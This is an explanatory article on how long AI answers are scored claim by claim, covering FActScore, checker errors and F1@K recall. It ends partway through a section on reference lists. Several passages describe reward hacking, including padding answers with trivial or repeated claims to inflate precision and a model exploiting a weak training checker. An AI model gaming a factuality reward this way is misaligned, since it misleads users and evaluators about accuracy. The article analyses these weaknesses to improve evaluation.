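# Scoring long AI answers claim by claim: how verdicts are combined and what the scores reward

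## From a long answer to a list of claims and verdicts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs or a whole report. A long answer tends to mix true and false statements, so a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't describe it well. Many researchers therefore score long answers claim by claim. They split the answer into short statements, check each one against evidence, and combine the results into one score. Different ways of combining the same results can rank models differently. If a developer trains a model on the score, the choice of method also affects what kind of answer the model learns to write.

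*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. One proposal, iterated amplification, builds a judgement on a hard question from answers to easier subquestions. Claim-by-claim scoring similarly divides the judgement of a long answer into smaller checks. Someone who cannot judge a long medical report as a whole may still be able to check whether a trial it cites enrolled 200 patients.

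Even a single claim can be hard to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied reports that AI agents with web search write on research questions. Such a report may contain hundreds of claims, and checking one can take hours. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check sentences from reports in their own fields, and hid among them sentences whose correct labels were already known. Working without help, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly. Four in five of these sentences contained a planted error, so the specialists must have mislabelled at least about a quarter of the faulty ones. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which experts audited labels and evidence proposed by increasingly capable AI agents.

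Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested fact-checking on more ordinary material, 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Average accuracy was 75.1% for individual paid raters, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among them and 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when people took over the sentences on which the AI had low confidence and saw the evidence it had found but not its judgment. At roughly that accuracy, an answer with 30 claims would still receive two or three wrong verdicts.

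### The pipeline

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model, the decomposer, turns each sentence of the answer into claims *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ. A retrieval module looks up evidence for each claim in a source such as Wikipedia or a web search engine. A verifier, usually another language model, reads each claim with its evidence and returns a verdict, supported or not supported. A rule then combines the verdicts. T is the number of claims the decomposer extracts from the whole answer, and S is the number the verifier labels supported.

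A claim is a short statement that can be checked on its own (papers also call it an atomic fact or subclaim). *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of extraction. A model writes that the Japanese Empress's flag has a similar chrysanthemum design to another flag, but smaller, on a white background and in a square shape. The extracted claims are that the flag features a chrysanthemum design, that it has a white background, and that it is square. They omit the design's smaller size, so that detail will not be checked. To limit such losses, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) has its decomposer preserve negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", any of which can change what a claim means.

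Extraction can also produce too many claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that an earlier pipeline called SAFE had split one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. SAFE also extracted the claim that 3.2 is a number. Their own method extracts only claims about a single event or state in the real world, and leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. Their extractor is given the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. Human raters chose between the two kinds of claim list 360 times and picked SAFE's only 26 times. Because T and S are counts, an extractor that turns one safe remark into four claims gives that remark four times the influence on the score.

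Song and colleagues use each claim as a Google search query and keep up to ten results as evidence. Bang and colleagues use only Wikipedia passages, because they want to know whether a model's answer agrees with text the model probably saw in training, and the live web would make that harder to tell. The meaning of a verdict therefore depends on the source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) make this explicit in *FActScore*, an early and influential version of the pipeline, where they check whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense. Looking up every claim separately is slow, since related claims trigger nearly the same search. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence of steps with one trained agent that groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it has found.

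Researchers also have to choose which verdicts a claim can receive. Song and colleagues began with three labels. A claim counted as supported if the evidence backed every part of it, as contradicted if the evidence went against at least one part, and otherwise as inconclusive. When human annotators labelled 320 claims, 176 came out supported (55%), 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the last two labels into one, "unsupported". In that sample, the search results were inconclusive for 135 of the 144 unsupported claims, and some of those 135 may well have been true. *DeepFact* keeps a separate label for inconclusive cases, and the fact-checking agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) sorts statements into Right, Wrong and Unknown.

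### A biography with six errors

An invented example will help compare the rules. A user asks a model for a biography of a chemist, mainly to learn which element she discovered. The answer contains T = 30 claims, a realistic number given that Min and colleagues found averages of 26 to 41 claims per biography for the three systems they studied. The checker correctly marks S = 24 claims (80%) as supported and the other six as false. One of the false claims names the wrong element, so the user gets a wrong answer to their main question. The other five are about peripheral details, such as the year of an honorary degree or the street where she grew up.

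Some systems judge units larger than a claim, so they would not produce the numbers 24 and 30 for this biography. Huang and colleagues label whole sentences to avoid the noise from imperfect claim extraction. If one part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. Jain and colleagues chose sentences over whole responses because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for sentences. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests answers based on a document in the prompt, judges each answer as a whole. If even one informative claim isn't grounded in the prompt, the answer is "not accurate". The benchmark also disqualifies answers that are faithful to the document but don't address the request. Its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), counts those as inaccurate.

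When the unit is larger than a claim, some of the combining happens inside the unit, where it is easy to overlook. If the biography's 30 claims are spread evenly over ten sentences, and a sentence passes only when all its claims are supported, the number that pass depends on where the six errors fall. Four sentences pass if the errors are in six different sentences, and eight pass if the errors fill two. The share of supported claims is 80% in both cases. Mixed sentences are common enough for this to matter. In Min and colleagues' sample of ChatGPT biographies, 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported information.

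### Measuring a model and training one

A score can measure a finished model without changing it, or serve as a reward during training. Training on a reward makes high-scoring answers more likely, by whatever route raises the score most easily. A rule that ranks existing models sensibly may still work badly as a reward, because training can produce answers that the rule's designers didn't anticipate.

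Measurements can also create incentives, though more slowly and through the people who use them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini also answered 75% wrongly, against 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to give a specific answer about half the time. A developer who wants to rank higher on accuracy therefore has a reason to build a model that guesses.

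Developers can use a score in training in several ways. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried three in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, so their paper is a convenient guide to the vocabulary.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, ran a claim checker on all of them, and used the scores only to choose the example, keeping the answer with the highest share of supported claims.

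*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question with one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely, relative to the worse one, than it is under a frozen reference copy of the model. For their pairs, Chen and colleagues again scored ten answers per question and picked the two whose scores differed most. They also required the two to be similar in length, because the more accurate answer is often shorter and the model might otherwise learn mainly to be brief.

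Both of these methods, as used here, work from answers collected beforehand. In *online reinforcement learning* the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, and each gets a reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common version. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average:

*A*(*y*ᵢ) = *R*(*y*ᵢ) − mean of *R* over the group.

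If four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.75 and the advantages are +0.15, +0.05, +0.05 and −0.25. Training then makes the first three answers more likely and the last one less likely. When all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question. The method also needs a fast checker. The original pipeline by Song and colleagues took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues rebuilt it to take under five seconds.

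Training of this kind often includes a *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty*, which grows as the model's probabilities for the next word move away from those of the model it started from. Weakening the penalty lets training gain more reward, but it preserves less of the original model's habits and leaves more room for *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its intended purpose. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case as a thought experiment, in which a model that recites the same accurate and detailed Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score very well on both accuracy and detail despite being useless.

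Because of reward hacking, it matters which checker is used to evaluate the model after training. If the model has learned to exploit a weakness in the training checker, its scores from that checker will rise even if its answers are no more accurate. Chen and colleagues trained with the fast version of their checker and evaluated with the original, and they treat the result as partial evidence that the model had not just adapted to one judge. The evidence does seem only partial, since both versions follow the same design and may share its blind spots. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses one fact-checking pipeline both to build training data and to evaluate the resulting models, though retrieval and verification differ somewhat between the two uses.

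### What the choice of a combining rule settles

Anyone who picks a rule for combining verdicts also decides how much an omission lowers the score, how much each claim counts, and whether correct claims can make up for errors. Papers do not always state these decisions, so readers sometimes have to work them out from the formula.

If the model had left out the sentence about the element, the biography would have 24 supported claims out of 29, and the share would rise from 80% to almost 83%, even though the user would still not know what the chemist discovered. A rule can penalize such an omission only if someone has specified what a complete answer should contain, either as a list of facts or, as in the measure F1@K, as a target number of supported claims. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test with long answers about videos, uses a list written for each question. It marks each claim on the list as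 *core*, which a complete answer must include, or *context*, which an answer may leave out but must not contradict. The judge labels every listed claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted.

Splitting claims into core and context is also a coarse way of weighting them. Min and colleagues weight every claim equally and say that this is an assumption. Under equal weights, naming the wrong element lowers the biography's score as much as naming the wrong street.

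If the model adds 30 correct but trivial claims to the biography, the share of supported claims rises to 54 out of 60, or 90%, even though all six errors remain. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* prevents this by combining verdicts with a logical AND, so one unfaithful claim flags the entire answer, however many correct claims it contains.

Developers' own figures show the difference between counting false claims and counting responses that contain an error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the stricter count, whether a response contains any error, and also checks whether the model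 repeats the particular error a user had flagged. The choice of count can even change which of two models scores better. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o on the share of incorrect claims, 12.7% against 12.9%, but slightly worse on the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim, 22.0% against 20.6%. Length is probably part of the reason, since longer answers have more places for a serious error and o3's responses also contained more correct claims, 7.7 on average against 6.8.

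## Claim precision: the share of claims that are supported

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims in the answer. The result is the answer's *claim precision*:

*P* = S/T

The chemist's biography has a claim precision of 24/30 = 0.80. To score a model, researchers usually average claim precision over many answers, which gives a short answer as much influence as a long one. If a model writes one answer with a single correct claim and another with 25 correct claims out of 50, its average precision is 0.75, although only 26 of its 51 claims (51%) are correct.

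### FActScore

The best-known version of this measure is FActScore, by Min and colleagues. Some earlier evaluations gave a text credit only if the evidence supported every part of it. Min and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two texts that both score zero under this rule, although 66.7% of the claims are supported in one and only 10.0% in the other. Other researchers had added a label for partial support, but annotators can easily disagree about what counts as partial. FActScore does not need that label because each claim is small enough for a yes-or-no verdict, and the share of supported claims shows how much of the text has support.

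Besides weighting claims equally, the definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because they meet these conditions fairly well. Some verdicts were still debatable, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced only one music video.

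For their main experiment, the researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people of varied nationality and prominence. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the claim lists and human annotators corrected them. A second group of annotators then checked each claim against Wikipedia. The work cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT's biographies scored 42.5%, ChatGPT's 58.3%, and those of PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. These figures describe the systems of early 2023 and are now out of date. ChatGPT scored 80% on the most prominent people but 16% on the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors late in a biography than at the start.

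The annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant to the request. The published percentages show that these claims stayed in the denominator, so each lowered the score as much as an unsupported claim. Excluding them would raise ChatGPT's score to about 65% and PerplexityAI's to about 85%. PerplexityAI gains more because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Min and colleagues built an automatic version to replace the annotators. It has no label for irrelevance and only checks whether Wikipedia passages support the claim.

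### How the cutting sets the weights

As with the remark about Longwood House, a fact counts for more when the extractor splits it into several claims. Suppose the text of the chemist's biography stays the same, but the extractor produces four overlapping claims that name the wrong element instead of one. The biography then has 24 supported claims out of 33, and its precision drops from 80% to 73%. If the extractor instead splits one correct fact about her university into four claims, precision rises to 82%.

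Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 language models. They split the same texts into claims with several methods, most of which prompt a language model, and the FActScores changed with the method. They also compared the methods by counting the extracted claims that the original sentences backed, which averaged between 20.0 and 42.3 per biography, depending on the method.

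The researchers' own method split text most finely. It is based on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements consist of atomic ones, so each claim states one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The original FActScore prompt often produces claims that repeat an earlier claim and add a detail, such as "she was a chemist," "she was a Swiss chemist," and "she was a Swiss chemist born in 1890." If she was not Swiss, one mistake produces two false claims.

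Extractors also produce claims that the text doesn't make. A method based on grammatical parsing produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, and about 14% of its claims had no basis in the sentence they came from. Such claims usually fail the check and count against the model that wrote the biography. Wanner and colleagues therefore recommend discarding any claim that its own sentence doesn't support. They also regard the score from the best method of splitting text into claims as the most reliable estimate of a text's true precision. Splitting text into smaller claims makes errors easier to locate, but it doesn't settle how much each fact should count, because a sentence packed with names and adjectives still yields more claims than a plain sentence that answers the question.

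People also disagree about how to divide text into claims. Min and colleagues' annotators split some of InstructGPT's claims in 18% of cases and merged some in 34%. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those. Even a single extractor can be inconsistent. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore, the pipeline by Song and colleagues, twice on the same answers. The two claim lists were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

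The evidence is mixed on whether smaller claims are easier to check. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports an experiment that cut each claim into two to four smaller facts and accepted the claim only if a document supported them all. GPT-4 became neither better nor worse at judging the claims, and results for specialised fact-checking models were mixed, while checking cost two to four times as much. Results in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggest that the evidence supplied matters more than the cutting itself. On one dataset, cutting raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each label) by about five points when every smaller claim came with its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when the same evidence was repeated for every smaller claim. On another dataset, adding smaller claims without matching evidence lowered balanced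 accuracy by about five points. The best way to cut may also vary from sentence to sentence. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) proposes adjusting the method to the input, because a fixed one may work poorly when inputs contain very different amounts of information.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Equal weights also make claim precision easy to inflate. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show this in *CORE* with the French footballer Adil Rami. An ordinary biography by a ChatGPT model scored 81.5%. The researchers then asked the model for something obviously true and easy to verify about Rami, repeated several times in different words. The model wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad, and plays in a football league. This text scored 100%, although it told the reader little more than his profession.

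Their remedy, Core, is a filter between extraction and checking. It takes the claims from any extractor and selects the ones that will count.

Core first gives each claim a weight for how informative it is. A user or a language model writes down a few general statements that hold for almost any subject of the same kind, for instance that the person exists, breathes, or is famous. A trained model estimates how probable the claim is, given each general statement *h*. The weight of claim *c* depends on the highest of these probabilities:

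*w*(*c*) = −log [max over *h* of *p*(*c* | *h*)]

A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and a claim with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues also removed claims that follow directly from a general statement before checking the rest.

Next, to limit repetition, another model tests whether one claim *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. If so, Core can keep only one of the two. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so only one of them can count, and the weights favour the longer one. The model also tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, and a minimum share of the selected claims must pass. Of the selections that meet these conditions, an optimisation program picks the one with the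 largest total weight. The checker examines only those claims, and the score is the share it accepts.

This procedure also blocks one kind of guessing. A model guessing how a coin landed could state both that it landed heads and that it landed tails, which would score 50%. If the extractor also produces the combined claim "heads and tails", Core selects the combined claim, because it is much less probable than its two parts would be together. That claim is false, so the score is zero.

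To test the filter, the researchers trained two small models to write poor biographies, some uninformative and some repetitive. They trained the models on examples of such writing and did not use the score as a reward. The results for one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, were as follows.

| Type of biography | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
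| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, scored 82.2% with uninformative biographies, far above Mistral's score with ordinary ones. With Core, GPT-2's score fell to 0.7%. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then padded the texts with trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did when Core was used.

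Core also changes the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions scored with the SAFE pipeline, Mistral's normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues tested only whether the scores behaved sensibly, so there is no human benchmark to show which number is closer to the truth. They add that other ways of inflating the score may still work, and that Core is only as good as the models that judge probability and entailment. Its weights also measure how surprising a claim is, not how important it is. Nobody could guess the street where the chemist grew up from the fact that she was a person, so a claim about the street should pass the filter easily, after which it counts as much as the claim about the element.

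A claim can also be specific, new and true without answering the question. Jiang and colleagues describe an optional relevance test, but widely used pipelines lack one. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore credited a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez with irrelevant but supported claims, such as that garden designers consider the soil type. In another biography, it twice counted the claim that a woman was a community leader, because the extractor had produced two nearly identical versions. When the researchers used a filter to stop crediting irrelevant claims, the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fell from 35% to 28% on biographies and from 62% to 49% on more varied requests. The real effect is probably smaller, since human annotators confirmed only 55% of a sample of the filter's "irrelevant" labels.

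### Errors by the checker

So far the verdicts themselves have been correct. Suppose instead that the checker accepts a share *a* of the true claims and a share *b* of the false ones. If the true precision is *P*, the measured precision will on average be

*aP* + *b*(1 − *P*)

A checker with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.20 accepts, on average, 22.8 of the 24 true claims in the chemist's biography and 1.2 of the six false ones. The resulting score of 24 out of 30, or 80%, is correct even though more than two verdicts are wrong, because the errors happen to cancel at this level of precision. The same checker raises a true precision of 40% to 50% and lowers one of 95% to 91%, so the gap between two such models shrinks from 55 points to 41.

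A checker with fixed error rates multiplies the gap between two models' scores by *a* − *b*. This factor can be calculated from balanced accuracy, which here equals (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. *ElementCheck* (2026) reports balanced accuracies of 0.71 to 0.75 for its fact-checking pipeline with three different verifier models, which corresponds to *a* − *b* between 0.43 and 0.50. With such checkers, a real difference of ten points between two models would appear as only four or five points.

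Min and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones for biographies written by three systems. With ChatGPT as the checker and Wikipedia passages as evidence, the automatic scores were 47.6% for InstructGPT (human score 42.5%), 65.1% for ChatGPT (58.3%) and 72.3% for PerplexityAI (71.5%). When ChatGPT erred, it usually accepted an unsupported claim. Without the passages, it scored its own biographies at 90.1%. A second checker, built on Meta's smaller LLaMA model, was worse at spotting individual unsupported claims. Its scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were still within 1.4 points of the human ones, because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. Its score for PerplexityAI was 9.9 points too low.

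If *a* and *b* were known, the true precision could be calculated as (measured − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). But the rates would have to be the same for every model being compared, and the FActScore data suggest that they are not. With ChatGPT as the checker, the scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT differ by 17.5 points, while their human scores differ by 15.8. If the rates were the same for both models, the measured gap could not be larger than the true one, because *a* − *b* is at most 1.

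The choice of checker can reverse a close ranking. In the results Min (2023) published with the FActScore code, GPT-4 scores 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6% with the ChatGPT checker, but GPT-4 scores 59.9% and ChatGPT 60.4% with the LLaMA-based checker. Across all 12 models, the two sets of scores still have a correlation of 0.99, so the choice of checker is unlikely to reverse large differences between models.

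The error rates also depend on how the extractor splits the text into claims. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that the checker tended to accept claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts, which raises *b*. *EAVer* reports wrongly accepted claims separately, as a "False Support Rate", and treats accepting them as the most consequential error a checker can make.

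Other pipelines err in the opposite direction. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so they found support for the other 35% of rejected claims. VeriScore accepted 35% of the claims in Llama's biographies. If the same rates hold there, about 57% of the claims have support (0.97 × 35% + 0.35 × 65%). This estimate is rough because the sample mixes answers from several models and leaves out the 22% of claims on which the two people disagreed.

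Missing evidence is one reason checkers reject true claims. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. Poor retrieval from the articles may explain part of the drop. Min and colleagues had found a smaller problem in 2023. They took 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the whole web, and found support for only three.

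### One correct sentence and fifty correct claims

A biography that makes a single claim and one that makes fifty both have a precision of 1 if every claim is correct. A refusal makes no claims, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, and anyone who uses the measure has to decide how to score it.

Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests in their main experiment, and they suspect this raised its score. They advise reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims next to the FActScore. Amatya and colleagues instead score an answer without claims as zero. One of the models they tested gave mostly one-word answers, and its precision on one set of requests was 10% under their convention. Leaving out the answers without claims would have raised it to 78%.

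The definition in the FActScore paper contains no penalty for short answers, but the code released by Min applies one by default. If an answer has *n* claims and *n* is at most 10, the code multiplies its precision by

exp(1 − 10/*n*)

This factor is about 0.0001 for one claim, 0.37 for five and 1 for ten. The single-claim answer therefore scores close to zero, while an answer with ten correct claims still ties with one that has fifty. According to the documentation, the penalty rarely changes the ranking of models unless some of them always write very short answers. The code also returns the score without the penalty, so two published FActScores are comparable only if both use the same penalty setting.

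Precision also fails to reflect differences in the number of claims real models make, though these differences are smaller. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly equal precision with the ChatGPT checker, but GPT-4 averaged 61 claims per biography, about 44 of them supported, while ChatGPT averaged 37, about 26 of them supported. Chen and colleagues therefore report, alongside precision, the number of supported claims, which they call the *detail level*. They also have a language model judge how helpful each answer is, since an answer can be correct but irrelevant.

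A detailed answer can still omit important facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen.

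## Recall: scoring what an answer leaves out

A claim that an answer never makes cannot lower its precision, so the gap in the biography of Mary I does not reduce its score. Leaving things out can even raise precision. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the precision of a model's biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. The longest biographies presumably contained several times as many correct facts as the shortest, yet they scored about four points lower.

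*Claim recall* is the share of the needed facts that an answer includes. It is easy to calculate when someone supplies the facts. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave models an instruction and a list of claims, and in most tasks asked them to include every claim and add no others. Recall is then the share of listed claims that the answer expresses. The lists averaged 12.5 claims for simple explanations and 50.5 for one set of biographies, so how much an answer should contain depends heavily on the request. Even with the list in the prompt, no model included every claim without adding others more than 30% of the time.

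An open question comes without such a list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, define ideal recall as the share of facts an answer covers out of all the relevant, correct facts that a high-quality answer should contain, but they treat this full set as something that cannot be observed directly. A biography of the chemist should surely name the element she discovered. Whether it should also name her doctoral supervisor or her children depends on who is asking and how much they want to read. Researchers therefore replace the unknown set with either a target number of facts or a reference list.

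### A target number of supported claims

Song and colleagues use a measure called F1@K, which they took from the earlier SAFE pipeline. K is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. For an answer with S supported claims, recall is

*R* = min(S/K, 1)

and the score combines it with claim precision, *P* = S/T:

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The score is zero when S is zero, so a refusal scores zero.

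The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose K is 26 and an answer makes a single, correct claim. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/26, or about 0.04. An ordinary average would give it 0.52, but F1@K gives it 0.07. *FactAlign* (2024) describes this kind of score as harder to exploit than precision, because a model that makes only a few statements is scored lower.

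The formula becomes simpler when S is at most K. Recall is then S/K, so 2*PR* equals 2S²/(TK) and *P* + *R* equals S(T + K)/(TK). Dividing the first by the second gives

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

The score is thus 2S/(T + K), where S is the number of supported claims, T is the number of claims made, and K is the number wanted. An answer with exactly K claims has an F1@K equal to its precision. Shorter answers score below their precision, and longer ones score above it unless every claim is supported. Once S passes K, recall stays at 1 and the score becomes 2S/(S + T), which depends only on precision. At K = 26, an answer with 26 claims therefore gets the same score as one with 50 if all the claims in both are correct.

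The chemist's biography has S = 24 and T = 30. With K = 64, its recall is 24/64 = 0.375 and its F1@K is 48/94, or 0.51. With K = 20, the same text and verdicts give a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 1.6/1.8, or 0.89.

### How the choice of K affects rankings

Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of request, using the median number of claims extracted per response across all 16 models they tested. K was 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts about specific objects and concepts, 26 for biographies, 21 for questions from two Reddit forums, and 11 for prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. Bang and colleagues used 32 for all their questions based on Wikipedia pages.

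Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per response, including unsupported ones, but recall counts only supported claims. A response with the median number of claims therefore falls short of full recall if any of them is unsupported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which also uses VeriScore, instead describes K as the median number of *supported* claims. Under that definition, about half of all responses have full recall. Published F1@K scores are comparable only if they use the same value of K.

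Using a median also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. If researchers add several wordy models, K rises and the other models' scores can fall, even though their answers haven't changed. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls such targets brittle because models' behaviour cannot reliably show how many facts a good response should contain.

Changing K can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model writes a longer biography of the chemist, with 45 supported claims out of 64. Its precision is 0.70, compared with 0.80 for the first biography.

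| K | F1@K, first biography (24 of 30) | F1@K, longer biography (45 of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The first biography scores higher for K up to 28, and the longer one scores higher from K = 29. Song and colleagues' value of K for biographies and the value Bang and colleagues use therefore give opposite rankings.

In Bang and colleagues' results, counting recall changed the order of two models. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba (65.2% against 52.8%), but its recall was lower (59.0% against 74.1%), and so was its F1@32, slightly (58.5% against 60.1%). If K were low enough for almost every answer to reach full recall, Haiku would probably have the higher F1.

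Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5% across their six domains, while an older version averaged 56.0%. They attribute the lower score to shorter responses, which averaged about nine sentences instead of 16. They question whether longer answers are always better, since facts late in an answer tend to be less accurate. For questions that need only a short reply, a model that answers directly loses recall if the other models add background.

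### Objections to counting

Chen and colleagues call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and doubt that the median reflects how many claims a complete answer could contain. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but this applies only to the plain ratio S/K, since Song and colleagues cap recall at 1. Chen and colleagues report the detail level instead, which avoids choosing K but leaves readers with two numbers per model and no rule for weighing them.

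A fixed K also ignores differences between questions, which is why Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise F1@K in *VERIFACT*. Setting K by domain only partly solves this. If K is 26, an answer to a simple question that needs five facts has a recall of 0.19 even if it gives all five, while an answer to a complex question that needs 100 facts reaches full recall with 26 of them.

A more serious objection is that the count ignores which facts are present. At K = 64, the chemist's biography scores 0.511. If the model corrects the name of the element, S rises to 25 and the score to 0.532. If it instead replaces the claim about the element with a true one about the street where she grew up, the score is also 0.532. If it deletes the claim and adds nothing, the score still rises to 0.516, even though the measure is meant to penalize omissions and the biography now omits the most important fact.

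Repetition raises the count too. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *FASTFACT* that existing extractors often produce overlapping claims, both within and across sentences. Overlap across sentences is common in texts with an overview, a body and a summary, and becomes more frequent as answers get longer. In one 19-sentence answer they inspected by hand, 39 of the 57 claims SAFE extracted had some defect, such as being redundant, ambiguous or impossible to verify. Suppose the chemist's biography ends with a summary that restates ten of its correct claims, and the extractor counts them again. S becomes 34 and T becomes 40, so F1@64 rises from 0.51 to 0.65 even though the summary adds no new information.

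Irrelevant facts also count toward recall under F1@K. Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. With enough of those facts, the answer would have full recall.

The score also depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. If it splits every claim of the chemist's biography in two, and both halves keep the original verdict, precision remains 0.80, but S doubles to 48 and T to 60, so F1@64 rises from 0.51 to 0.77. The real extractors that Wanner and colleagues compared differ by this much. A value of K therefore makes sense only for the extractor that produced it.

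Errors in checking also matter, and averages can hide them. Wan and colleagues compared their automatic scores, a variant of F1@K, with scores based on human corrections to the claims and verdicts. The overall averages almost matched, at 0.780 and 0.792, but the automatic score was much too high for biographies (0.677 against 0.522) and too low for another dataset, HelloBench (0.774 against 0.889).

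One defence of F1@K is that repetition and relevance should be measured separately. He and colleagues take this view of their own task, scoring only whether an answer includes the listed claims and leaving whether it follows the instruction to a separate test. Similarly, a filter such as Core can remove repeated claims before they are counted, and Chen and colleagues have a language model judge helpfulness separately. This separation is reasonable when researchers report the measures together. It helps less when F1@K appears alone in a ranking or when a developer uses it as a training reward. In training, the incentives also depend on how confident the model is in each additional claim. Nor does the separation answer the objection about the element, because a filter that removes claims cannot detect a missing one.

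### Lists made from other answers

With a reference list, recall is the fraction of listed facts that the answer covers. If the list for the chemist has 20 facts and her biography covers 14 of them, but not the element, its recall is 0.70. The repetitive summary would leave recall unchanged, because each listed fact counts only once. Replacing the street with the element would raise recall to 0.75, if the street is not on the list.

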